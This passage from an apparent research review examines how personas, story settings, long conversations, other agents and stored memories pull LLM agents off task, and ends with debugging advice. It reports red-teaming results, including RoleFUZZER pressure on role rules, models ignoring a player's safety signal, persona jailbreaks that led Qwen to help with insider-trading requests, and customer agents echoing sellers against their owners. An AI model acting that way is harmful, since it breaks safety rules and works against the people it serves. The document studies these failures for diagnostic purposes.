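Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what a model learned from instruction training, such as tone, formatting and when to refuse, but interferes with what it learned in pre-training, such as facts. This would explain why the same role can improve a report but introduce errors into a calculation. However, they decide which kind of training some results reflect only after seeing them. For example, reasoning scores rose while mathematics scores fell, and they attribute the reasoning gain partly to better formatting.

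Hu and colleagues also found that in two models trained on the output of a reasoning model, nearly any persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the question. They think the longer prompt encouraged these models to reason at greater length. An improvement after adding "You are a senior buyer" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is drawing on knowledge of buying.

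In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. They started with real chat logs in which a user had assigned the model a role and then asked for something substantial, such as a plan, a guideline or code. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

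A program checked the constraints. A language model rated the rest of the work from 1 to 5, using a checklist for each task that didn't mention the role. "Expert depth" includes priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. "Completeness" is whether the result follows the right procedure and is ready to use.

| Model | Constraints met without a role | Constraints met with a role | Change in expert depth | Change in completeness |
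|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

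Every model met the constraints less often when given a role, with drops of 17 to 30 percentage points. Larger size didn't prevent this, as the largest Qwen model's rate fell more than the smallest's. The decline was almost the same after the researchers adjusted for answer length, so longer answers don't explain it. It was greatest for constraints on what the answer contained and smaller for those on its outer structure.

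The models scored between 75% and 89% without a role, but all fell to between 52% and 60% with one. Most of them may have failed on the same requests once a role was added. If so, reading those requests would show whether the role distracted the models or conflicted with the constraints in a way the researchers missed.

The gains in depth and completeness were less uniform. They were largest in the four Qwen models, and the main judge was also a Qwen model. Ji and colleagues had judges from three other companies rescore 200 pairs, and the gains remained positive. The main judge also agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The gains therefore seem real, but not every model showed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no change in depth and became less complete, and the small rise in Llama's depth could be chance.

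In one published example, adding a role to a request made the answer more specific and raised its depth rating from 1.0 to 4.2. The user asked for a framework, with code, to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model covered how to handle the small number of septic patients in the data and warned that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

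More specific answers also give a model more chances to invent details. When the largest Qwen model was given a role, 7.3% of its answers contained specifics that nothing in the conversation supported, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions. Ji and colleagues didn't check whether these were false. The increase over answers without a role was small and disappeared after they adjusted for length, so the role seems to cause invention mainly by making answers longer.

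These were writing tasks without tools, so the results may not carry over to agents. A tool call has a fixed outer structure, and roles damaged that kind of constraint least. An instruction such as "never order more than two cases" restricts the call's content and may be more at risk. Nobody has tested this, but a role might leave the shop's agent able to place orders and make it more likely to exceed the limits on them.

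### The story around the task

A persona usually comes with a setting. The instruction "You are the shop's manager" gives the model a role and also places the task in a shop. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tried to separate persona from setting by writing three detective-style games with the same decisions but different stories. In these games, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island, a support engineer traces a computer fault, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

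The researchers matched the games in several ways:

- Each game has four stages in a fixed order, in which the agent classifies the problem, identifies it, traces it and resolves it.
- Each stage has a limit on turns. At the end of a stage the program clears the agent's memory and carries over only its answer.
- In every turn the agent picks from a menu of four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another place.
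- The agent can use each source of information only once per stage, so it can't simply collect everything.

The three games each have six locations and seven scenarios, with slightly different numbers of documents and characters. An agent that responded only to the structure of the problem should therefore behave much the same in all three.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personas, which described ways of learning, such as "methodical" or "sociable". The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. GPT-4o's choices show the size of the effect. The rest of its actions were moves.

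| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The agent talked more than four times as often in the disease story as in the computer story. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, in which medical texts contain a lot of consultation and computing texts often refer to documents. They predicted that a fourth game, set in a restaurant kitchen, would produce more talk than the average of the first three, and it did (21% compared with 18%). Replacing menu words such as "talk" with meaningless codes did not shrink the differences between the stories, so the wording of the menu isn't the cause.

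A developer who compares a chatty agent in one job with a quiet agent in another could easily mistake an effect of the setting for an effect of the persona. In these games, talking means questioning a character who may know something, so it is a valid action and not a text-only turn. Whether talking helped depended on the model. In the disease story, GPT-4o succeeded less often when it talked more, while Llama succeeded slightly more often.

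In comparing story with persona, Wang and colleagues count the role of student, engineer or detective as part of the story, because it changes with the setting. Many developers would call that role the persona. The result shows that a description of temperament has less influence on the mix of actions than the job and setting together, so it doesn't mean that telling an agent what job it has makes little difference.

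Temperament still strongly affected success. In Llama's runs of the disease story, some personas succeeded in all 21 of their sessions and others in none. A persona can therefore have a much smaller effect than the story on how often an agent talks or reads, and still determine whether the agent completes the task.

The personas had little consistent effect across stories, except when their descriptions named something the agent could do. One sociable persona preferred "conversation" and "discussion". Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms, such as "collaborative epistemic exchange", and measured how similarly each version shifted the agent's behaviour across stories. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation, the score fell from 0.22 for the concrete version to 0.01 for the abstract one. Even the concrete version had only a modest effect that carried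 over between stories.

### From a character to a decision

A persona may change an agent's words more easily than its choices, because a model can imitate how a general talks without working out what a general would do in a particular position. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, tested whether models can translate a persona into choices in a board game of world conquest similar to Risk.

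The 50 personas ranged from a geopolitical strategist and a retired intelligence officer to a small child laughing at a street performer. Before a game, the model, in character, set priorities for the player, such as how strongly to favour attacks on the leading opponent. A program then played the game, choosing moves at random but giving more weight to those that fitted the priorities.

The researchers tried two ways of setting the priorities. In the direct method, the model read the rules and assigned a number to each priority. In the second method, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a program converted the answers into numbers. One item asked how true it was that the player preferred to expand into quieter regions. Answering "very true" raised the priorities for attacking weak opponents and lowered those for attacking strong ones.

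With the questionnaire and GPT-4, personas that sounded like strategic thinkers won more. The correlation between this trait and playing strength was 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in another, but only 0.08 and 0.05 with the direct method. Two of the other three models showed a broadly similar contrast, while Llama 3's results were weaker.

So the personas contained information that could help in the game, but the models mostly failed to use it when they had to base decisions directly on a character. Similarly, the chief executive in Anthropic's shop made decisions that didn't match its words.

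The evidence is limited, most importantly because the model only set the priorities once, before the game. It never chose a move and could not interrupt play by talking. The personas also played only against each other, so the tournaments rank the personas but don't show whether a player with a persona beats one without. The questionnaire players' rankings agreed only weakly between the two GPT-4 runs (correlation 0.28), and a persona afraid of throwing things away finished in the top five of one run.

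### When staying in character competes with the task

The argument for personas is that a role brings knowledge with it. A short phrase such as "as a data scientist" can replace a long list of things to consider, and Ji and colleagues found that most models produced deeper and more complete work with that phrase. The argument is strongest when the role matches the task. A good shop manager who sees six cans of cola left would order more, so a model playing a manager should place the order. On this view, a persona could even protect an agent against stalling, because only chatting would be out of character for a manager.

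The case against personas starts from the same view of how models work. With a persona, each turn should fit the character as well as advance the task. Often one turn can do both. But a tool call that orders two cases of cola is the same whatever the persona, so a model told to sound like a pirate can only do so in text. The more the instructions emphasise the voice, the more they push the model to write something that displays it. A turn spent telling a story about the sea fits the character but does not advance the task.

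This argument assumes that a model sometimes gives up part of the task to satisfy the role, and that it does this by leaving out tool calls. The drop in constraints met by all eight of Ji and colleagues' models is consistent with the first assumption, although they didn't show that staying in character caused the drop. None of the experiments described here directly supports the second assumption.

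*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when goals conflict. The researchers gave three models roles with written rules, then searched for simulated users who would lead the models to break them. A tutor, for example, must not hand over complete solutions, and a job interviewer must keep to a structured assessment. The models broke rules most often when the rules required them to withhold something the user wanted. Qwen3-32B clearly broke the tutor's rule in 83.6% of conversations and the interviewer's in 81.1%. These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the users to put pressure on the rules, so they don't measure how often the model would break them in ordinary use.

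In these conversations, the model usually followed the user when the user's request conflicted with its role. Ghate and colleagues think this happens because the model was trained to be helpful. If the habit carries over to agents, an agent may give up its persona much more readily than it gives up a request from a customer or colleague.

Ghate and colleagues also tested the role of a menacing game character, and the results varied by model. The character had to stay in role but also respect a player's signal that the scene had become too much. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B ignored such signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, respectively, continuing the role-play despite an explicit safety rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite problem, breaking character in 73% of conversations. The researchers suggest that its safety training made it less willing to play a villain.

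Given the same instructions, one model may stay in character at the expense of a more important rule while another abandons the character. A persona that causes trouble in one model could therefore be harmless in another, which may be one reason Cao and colleagues found such different effects across models. A conflict between persona and task also doesn't by itself predict that an agent will talk instead of acting, because the agent may drop the persona.

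### Lower scores and missing tool calls

None of these studies measured how often role-play replaced a tool call, and in most of them the setup made that impossible. Ji and colleagues' models had no tools, and Hu and colleagues' models answered questions. Wang and colleagues' agents had to choose an action from a menu every turn, and in Licato and colleagues' game a program made all the moves. Ghate and colleagues counted broken rules. One of their roles was a web agent, but violating its company's policies isn't the same as failing to take an action.

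Cao and colleagues came closest, because their agents could fail to act, but their paper reports only scores. A low score in the card game could come from at least three kinds of agent: one that chooses legal but poor moves, one that tries to make a good move but gets the format wrong, and one that stays in character and makes no move.

*AgentBench* labels how each run ends, so the records needed to tell these apart may exist. Across the models it tested, 38.5% of card games ended because the agent broke the required format and 10.2% because it chose an invalid action. *AgentBench* suggests that the game's long and complicated rules confused some models. If a persona raised the share of format errors, someone would still have to read those turns to see whether they contained role-play or failed attempts at a move.

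*AgentBench* also prompts agents to give a thought and an action in the same turn, so counting the words written in character would exaggerate the problem. It is more useful to count the turns that contain role-play but no valid action, and to compare that number between runs that differ only in the persona.

Until someone measures this, the strength of the evidence depends on the symptom. If an agent with a persona ignores explicit limits, it is reasonable to suspect the persona, because all eight models that Ji and colleagues tested became worse at following constraints when they had a role. If the agent performs badly at a complicated game, the cause may be the persona, the chat greeting, or chance. If it stops calling tools and starts telling stories, the competing-goals argument is a plausible explanation, but these experiments didn't test it.

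## How long conversations and other agents pull a model off its task

A developer writes a persona once, at the start of a run, but the conversation keeps growing, so after a few hours the persona may be a small part of the input. If the other speaker is also a model, there may be nobody in the conversation to notice that the work has stopped.

### An instructor and an assistant

In CAMEL, a two-model system that Li, Hammoud and colleagues published in 2023, a person supplied only a rough idea and two occupations. Both models were GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructor gave one instruction at a time, and the assistant had to carry it out, although in the main set of conversations it had no tools and could only write its solution.

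Four failures kept recurring, and CAMEL's prompts contain rules that address them.

| Failure | What happens | Closest rule in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Role flipping | The assistant starts giving instructions, or the instructor starts carrying them out. | Both prompts forbid flipping roles, and the assistant's prompt also forbids it to instruct. |
| Repeated instructions | The assistant restates the instruction as its answer. | The assistant must write a specific solution to each instruction. |
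| Empty promises | The assistant writes "I will..." and delivers nothing. | Each answer must begin with the word "Solution" and give details and examples. |
| Endless thanks | The models thank each other or say goodbye over and over. | The instructor must keep instructing until the task is complete, then send only a fixed end marker. |

The program around the models also set limits, such as ending a conversation after three rounds without an instruction from the instructor or once the conversation reached 40 messages.

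The prompt rules control the form of an answer better than its content. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis et al., 2024) reproduces a CAMEL conversation in which an agent playing an actor has to help one playing an accountant prepare financial reports. The accountant asks for three months of bank statements. Under the heading "Solution", the actor says it will retrieve them and provide them securely, then ends with the required "Next request." The answer follows the format, but it is an empty promise. By the ninth message, the accountant, who should be giving instructions, is promising to enter the expenses into the software, and the actor replies "Next request, please" without offering a solution.

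Conversations with a flip contained 20.1 messages on average, compared with 14.4 for all conversations. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that models find it hard to keep a role over a long exchange. However, longer conversations also have more messages in which a flip can occur. If every message carries the same small risk, a conversation's chance of containing a flip is proportional to its length, and the average length of flipped conversations is

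μ + σ²/μ

where μ is the average length of all conversations and σ is their standard deviation. With μ = 14.4, a standard deviation of about 9 messages would be enough to produce an average of 20.1. Such a spread is quite possible when the limit is 40.

The timing of the flips is better evidence. They rarely occurred in the first six messages, which make up about two fifths of an average conversation. If the risk were constant, roughly two fifths of the flips would have occurred there. Flipping rates also varied by occupation, with a tenfold difference between web developers and accountants that conversation length did not explain.

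Das and colleagues also looked at 200 conversations from a different system, in which several characters solve a puzzle together. In 66 of them, at least one character digressed, for instance by restating a clue everyone had already seen. The group reached the right answer in 53.0% of those conversations and in 72.4% of the others. Digression may have caused some of the errors, but harder puzzles could also lead to both digression and wrong answers.

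### Customers who talk like the hotel

Unlike CAMEL's two models, agents that trade with each other don't share a goal, so an agent that forgets which side it is on can cost its owner money. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by pairing a customer agent with a seller agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies. Each agent had its own tools, instructions and private scoring rule, and received only message text from the other. The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer agent, which differed in model and reasoning effort, against three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

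In one conversation, a hotel offers late checkout for another $20, bringing the total to $160. The customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replies "I've saved that offer for you" and asks if there is anything else it can help with. The hotel then books the room. In the study's sample prompt, the customer loses one point for each dollar it spends and gains three for late checkout. If this customer had the same scoring rule, adding late checkout would have lowered its score by 17 points.

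Other echoes are harmless or even profitable. A customer agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tells the hotel "We look forward to welcoming you", but only after the two have agreed on a price and the hotel has confirmed the room. A car buyer speaks as if it owned the dealership and offers to include a $500 camera while lowering the total from $36,000 to $35,000, and the seller accepts. An echoing rate counts confused roles, including some in conversations that end in a good deal for the confused agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that deal values varied widely within a single configuration, but this finding doesn't show how much of the variation came from echoing.

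Echoing rates varied widely between models. GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations, depending on the type of deal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64% to 73%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when ordering supplies to 58% when buying a car. The small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5%, less than many larger models, so size doesn't explain the pattern. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o, the judge for these figures, agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. On another sample, it found echoing in 28.0% of cases, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46.2%.

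Reasoning helped only a little. Customer agents running on reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% without reasoning, and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models rarely checked in their reasoning whether a message suited their own role. After the hotel had confirmed a booking, one customer agent reasoned that it had the offer "safely tucked away in my system now" and should wrap up politely.

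Clarifying the role did not solve the problem either. The shortest prompt began "You are a customer agent", which is easy to read as "customer service agent". The most explicit version told the model that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in most conversations. All versions of the hotel prompt also told the agent to be "conversational and friendly". Shekkizhar and colleagues did not vary that line, so it is unknown how much it contributed.

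The customer echoed more often than the seller in all three types of deal. This makes sense if chat tuning mainly teaches models to serve people, because playing a hotel clerk is close to what they practised and playing a guest is the opposite. In another test, with a doctor and a patient, most models didn't echo at all, although one model playing the patient began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

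Counting finished deals would not have revealed echoing, since 93.2% of all runs ended in a deal. That figure combines runs with and without echoing, and the researchers looked for echoing only in completed runs, so it can't show whether an echoing agent is less likely to complete a deal.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations usually ended before turn 10. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to its instructions as the conversation grows. The stage of the deal may matter too. In several published examples, the customer copies phrases such as "you're all set", which a clerk uses when confirming a booking. Confirmations come at the end, so an agent that imitates them would also echo late. Longer negotiations with the same ending would help separate the two explanations.

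### A form with two fields

The most effective remedy in the study required each agent to answer in a fixed structure with two fields. The agent writes a short description of who it is in the "role" field and its complete reply in the "message" field. The harness passes only the message to the other agent.

With this form, a customer agent writes that it is a customer immediately before each reply, and the model continues from there. The statement is always recent, however long the conversation, and the partner never sees it. Rates fell to about 9% on average.

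The result covers 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models, which had the worst problem, because they could not combine tools with structured output at the time. So the 9% can't be compared with the highest rate of about 70%, or with the 32.8% for all reasoning models. The position of the reminder also matters. When the researchers instead added the role to the agent's past messages every few turns, the agent began writing the reminders itself and sending them to its partner.

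The form only requires the agent to state its role, so an agent can fill in "customer" and still write like a clerk. Similarly, a CAMEL assistant could write "Solution" and then give a promise instead of a solution.

### Whose words are whose

A chat model learns to write the messages labelled as the assistant's, so when two models talk, each needs a transcript that labels its own messages that way. If a program gives both models the same transcript with fixed labels, the labels are wrong for at least one of them.

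Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system that generates conversations between a client and someone who responds, propose this as one of three causes of echoing:

- **Ambiguous labels.** The client reads a transcript in which its own messages have the user's label and its partner's have the assistant's. It may then continue the partner's part.
- **Training as an assistant.** Chat tuning rewards advice and explanation, so a model playing a client tends to return to giving them.
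- **A feedback loop.** When one agent slips out of its role, the slip enters the other agent's input and makes a similar slip more likely there.

SPASM changes only the speaker labels. Its program stores each message as a pair (s, c), where s is the speaker and c is the text. Before agent i writes, it converts every pair to (φᵢ(s), c), where φᵢ(s) is "self" if s = i and "partner" otherwise.

| Speaker | Label in a shared transcript | Label the client sees in SPASM | Label the responder sees in SPASM |
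|---|---|---|---|
| Client | User | Self | Partner |
| Responder | Assistant | Partner | Self |

Luo and Laban compared this with an ordinary shared transcript in nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the shared transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the new labels. A judge model still flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, so echoing disappeared completely only if the annotators were right and the judge was wrong. Even by the judge's count, the rate for two copies of GPT-4o-mini fell from 76.0% to 7.2%.

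The new labels reduced slower changes in the persona much less. The researchers asked the client about its values, motivation and way of coping with stress before the conversation and again at intervals. They converted the answers to vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the first answer and a later one. On this scale, where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, the new labels reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042. For DeepSeek's answers about motivation, the difference could be due to chance.

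Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all echoing. In the code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their reminders, an agent's own messages already have the assistant's label. Their agents' messages therefore seem to have been labeled correctly, yet some agents still echoed in most conversations. Either of the other two explanations could account for those cases, and *SPASM* tests neither separately. Developers should still check the labels first, because fixing them is easy and requires no new prompt.

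### Each message as evidence

The feedback loop can also produce thanks and celebration even when the agents haven't swapped roles. Each model has to use the text so far, including its partner's messages, to infer what kind of conversation it is in. Its reply then becomes evidence for the partner's inference.

Models don't literally calculate odds, but an example with invented numbers shows how a few messages that mean little individually can change the character of a conversation. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 50 that it is in a farewell scene, where people exchange compliments, and not in a business discussion. If each warm message is twice as likely in a farewell scene, then after six of them the odds are 2⁶ = 64 to 50, and the farewell scene is now more likely. If a notice then arrives that the cola has run out, and such a message is eight times as likely in a business discussion,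 the odds fall to 8 to 50.

When two models talk, each warm message is partly a reply to the previous one, so the sixth adds little information about the task but still reinforces the loop. A customer, a supplier or a tool result can interrupt this by introducing a fact that neither model wrote. The two Claude agents in Anthropic's shop, which sometimes chatted all night, were mostly reading each other's messages.

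Anthropic saw the loop most clearly when it had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal prompts, such as a statement that they had complete freedom. The system card for Claude 4, a May 2025 report on the models' tests, says that in 90% to 100% of these conversations the copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness, then to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and some consisted of emojis or nearly empty messages. In a set of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

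These copies had no task to neglect. Anthropic's automated safety tests are more relevant to a working agent because they gave the models specific tasks or roles, and about 13% of interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns. Some of the tasks were harmful, and a model might drift into poetry more readily when the alternative is to help with something dangerous. Even so, an assigned task does not always keep a model out of that state.

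### The fading system prompt

A model can also stop following its instructions without another agent's influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots system prompts, let them talk to each other and repeatedly tested whether they still followed the instructions. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

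One proposed explanation for why models drift off task in long conversations is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Attention weights always add up to 1, so the system prompt has to share them with every token added to the conversation. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 20,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and newer ones have more training on long inputs, so the decline may be less steep.

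As the system prompt's influence fades, an agent's next action depends on the text that has filled the input since. Tool results push the prompt further back just as chat messages do, but a record full of tool results makes further tool calls more likely, so fading alone doesn't predict that an agent will start to chat.

### Finding the Assistant inside the model

Li, Liu and colleagues studied characters that a system prompt had assigned. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked whether a model can also drift away from the ordinary assistant it plays by default. They looked for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes each token. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis in four steps:

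1. They had each model play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different system prompts per character. They also collected answers from the model as itself.
2. A second model discarded answers that did not express the character.
3. For each character, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers.
4. They took the average for the ordinary assistant and subtracted the average for all the characters that the model had fully played.

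The difference is a direction in activation space, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply's activations onto it gives a single number for how much the model resembles its default self at that moment. Evaluators and consultants lie near the assistant's end of the axis, while ghosts and bards lie near the other end. The researchers separately calculated the direction along which the characters differ most from one another, and it is close to the Assistant Axis.

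Moving the models' activations along this axis changed their behavior. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked for its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing further made the models write mystical or theatrical prose, especially Llama and Gemma. The style resembles that of Claude's spiritual conversations, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism caused them.

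### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other models act as users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. In conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI, all three models drifted far from the assistant's end. In coding and writing conversations, they drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range.

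A long conversation does not always move a model away from its default persona. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical advice kept the models near their default. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The latest message therefore matters more than the model's earlier position, although that message also depends on the conversation before it.

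A model can also return to its assistant persona after drifting into another role. In one case, a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in illegal insider information, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. After the user asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, Qwen's activations moved back into the range typical of the assistant. When the user then asked for a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated samples.

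An agent that keeps receiving concrete work may therefore drift less. The evidence is limited, because the models had no tools or system prompt and 15 turns is short for an agent. The models also either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off.

The axis measures how closely a model's character resembles the default assistant, so an agent can stall and still score near the assistant end. An agent that politely announces an order and waits for a reply is behaving much like a default chat assistant, while an agent that talks like a pirate but places every order on time might score worse. Echoing could also look like an improvement, because a customer agent that starts talking like a helpful clerk is probably returning to the model's default. Nobody has measured where echoing agents fall on the axis, but a developer who used it to detect failing agents might miss them.

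### Limiting the activations

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a lower limit on the model's position along the axis, a method they call activation capping. At selected layers the program replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the limit. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 2, the minimum is −3, so the program adds 3v and brings the projection up to 5.

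The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical value and applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with prompts that use a persona to trick a model into harmful answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop overall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because the researchers chose the best settings using these tests, the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new prompts.

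None of the tests involved tools, so it is unknown whether capping makes an agent act more. Capping could do harm when the assigned role differs from the default assistant. For example, an agent playing a hotel guest might be pulled towards the helpful assistant and start acting like the clerk. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which developers who use a model through an API usually don't have.

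### Preferences from earlier conversations

Many agents store facts about their users and add them to the input of later runs, so a remark from an unrelated conversation can affect the work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the agent later has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data where a comprehensive one is needed. The agent makes the right tool call at the right time but gets one setting wrong, so counts of text-only turns and of tool calls would both look normal.

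The researchers wrote 105 work scenarios and ran each with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a personal trait such as impatience or thrift. They calculated the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories of a trait.

Dabas and colleagues designed this as a worst case, rewriting each scenario several times to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Some of the drift also came from shared words, as when a memory mentions something "quick" and the tool has a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

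In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty. Pushing the activations the other way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. So the model seems to treat a description of its user as an instruction. Memory software can make this worse because it often keeps the preference but drops the circumstances in which the user expressed it.

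Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% with neutral memories. Using a separate model to filter the memories beforehand removed every harmful one in these scenarios, where the user's private life had nothing to do with the job. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the memories that the agent needed. In one of those cases, an agent planning meals needed to remember that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, because this implies a vegetarian diet.

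## Finding the cause and changing the prompt or the program

A persona, a chatty partner, a long history and a misconfigured tool can all produce the same text-only turn, but each needs a different fix. A developer can tell these causes apart by rerunning the same tasks with one thing changed. Some faults take only minutes to find and are worth ruling out first.

### Faults to rule out first

The first place to look is the model's raw output, because the interface may hide part of it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that when a developer switches off thinking, the model's private reasoning before it replies, the model occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text. The turn ends normally, but the call never runs, and the stray text stays in the history and affects later turns. Telling the agent to be more persistent would not address this problem. Anthropic's main remedy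 is to leave thinking on and lower the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

Other settings can make an agent look silent or stuck. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model sends its short progress notes in blocks that are empty by default, so a user may see nothing for minutes while the agent works. Google Cloud recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature (how random its sampling is) at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping. In very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 occasionally offers to stop and hand over its work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says this happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, and recommends hiding it.

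The agent may also be obeying an instruction that the developer has forgotten. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a prompt block for agents that handle money, which forbids Claude from releasing any payment itself, even an approved one. If the shop's developer pasted in the whole block, the agent might prepare an order for cola and then stop, and in the log it would appear to have stalled. If an agent is meant to make payments, Anthropic tells developers to leave out two of the block's sentences and have a person approve each payment.

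According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra can be sensitive to instructions in "skills", files of reusable guidance that an agent loads for particular jobs. An unclear or contradictory line in a skill may make the model pause early. OpenAI suggests telling the model that whenever a skill makes it pause, it should name the file, quote the line and distinguish what the file requires from its own interpretation. The model's explanation may be wrong, since models can make up reasons after the fact, as Luna apparently did about its shop's opening hours. Deleting the quoted line and repeating the run will test the explanation.

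Finally, a person should try to finish the task using only the agent's tools. If they can't, the developer should repair the tools or the task before changing the prompt. This check would have quickly revealed the robot's broken charger.

### Changing one thing at a time

The developer then runs a fixed set of tasks with the original agent and records the five counts described earlier. In each further set of runs, the developer keeps the same tasks and changes one thing.

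| Change | If the agent now acts more often, suspect | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona but keep the job and its rules | A character that competes with the task | The prompt is shorter. Neutral text of the same length controls for this. |
| Reword the story but keep the tools and duties | A setting that encourages conversation | The new wording states the duties more clearly. |
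| Replace the other agent with fixed, factual messages | Echoing, or a loop of pleasantries | The fixed messages contain information that the agent lacked. |
| Replace the history with a short factual summary | Earlier talk that the model is continuing, or a system prompt that has lost influence | The summary gives away the next step. |
| Require a tool call in every turn | A habit of replying in text, if the calls are useful | The share of turns with a call rises automatically, so only task success counts. |
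| Change the model | The first model's training or ability | The new model uses a different format for tool calls. |

The sequence matters because the first three changes are easy to make and leave the rest of the agent intact. Requiring a tool call is more drastic, but even a failure helps identify the cause. If the shop's agent places the right order when it has to make a call, it was able to act all along. If it instead looks up the stock for the fifth time, it may lack information or a suitable tool, or its own record may show that the order has already gone out.

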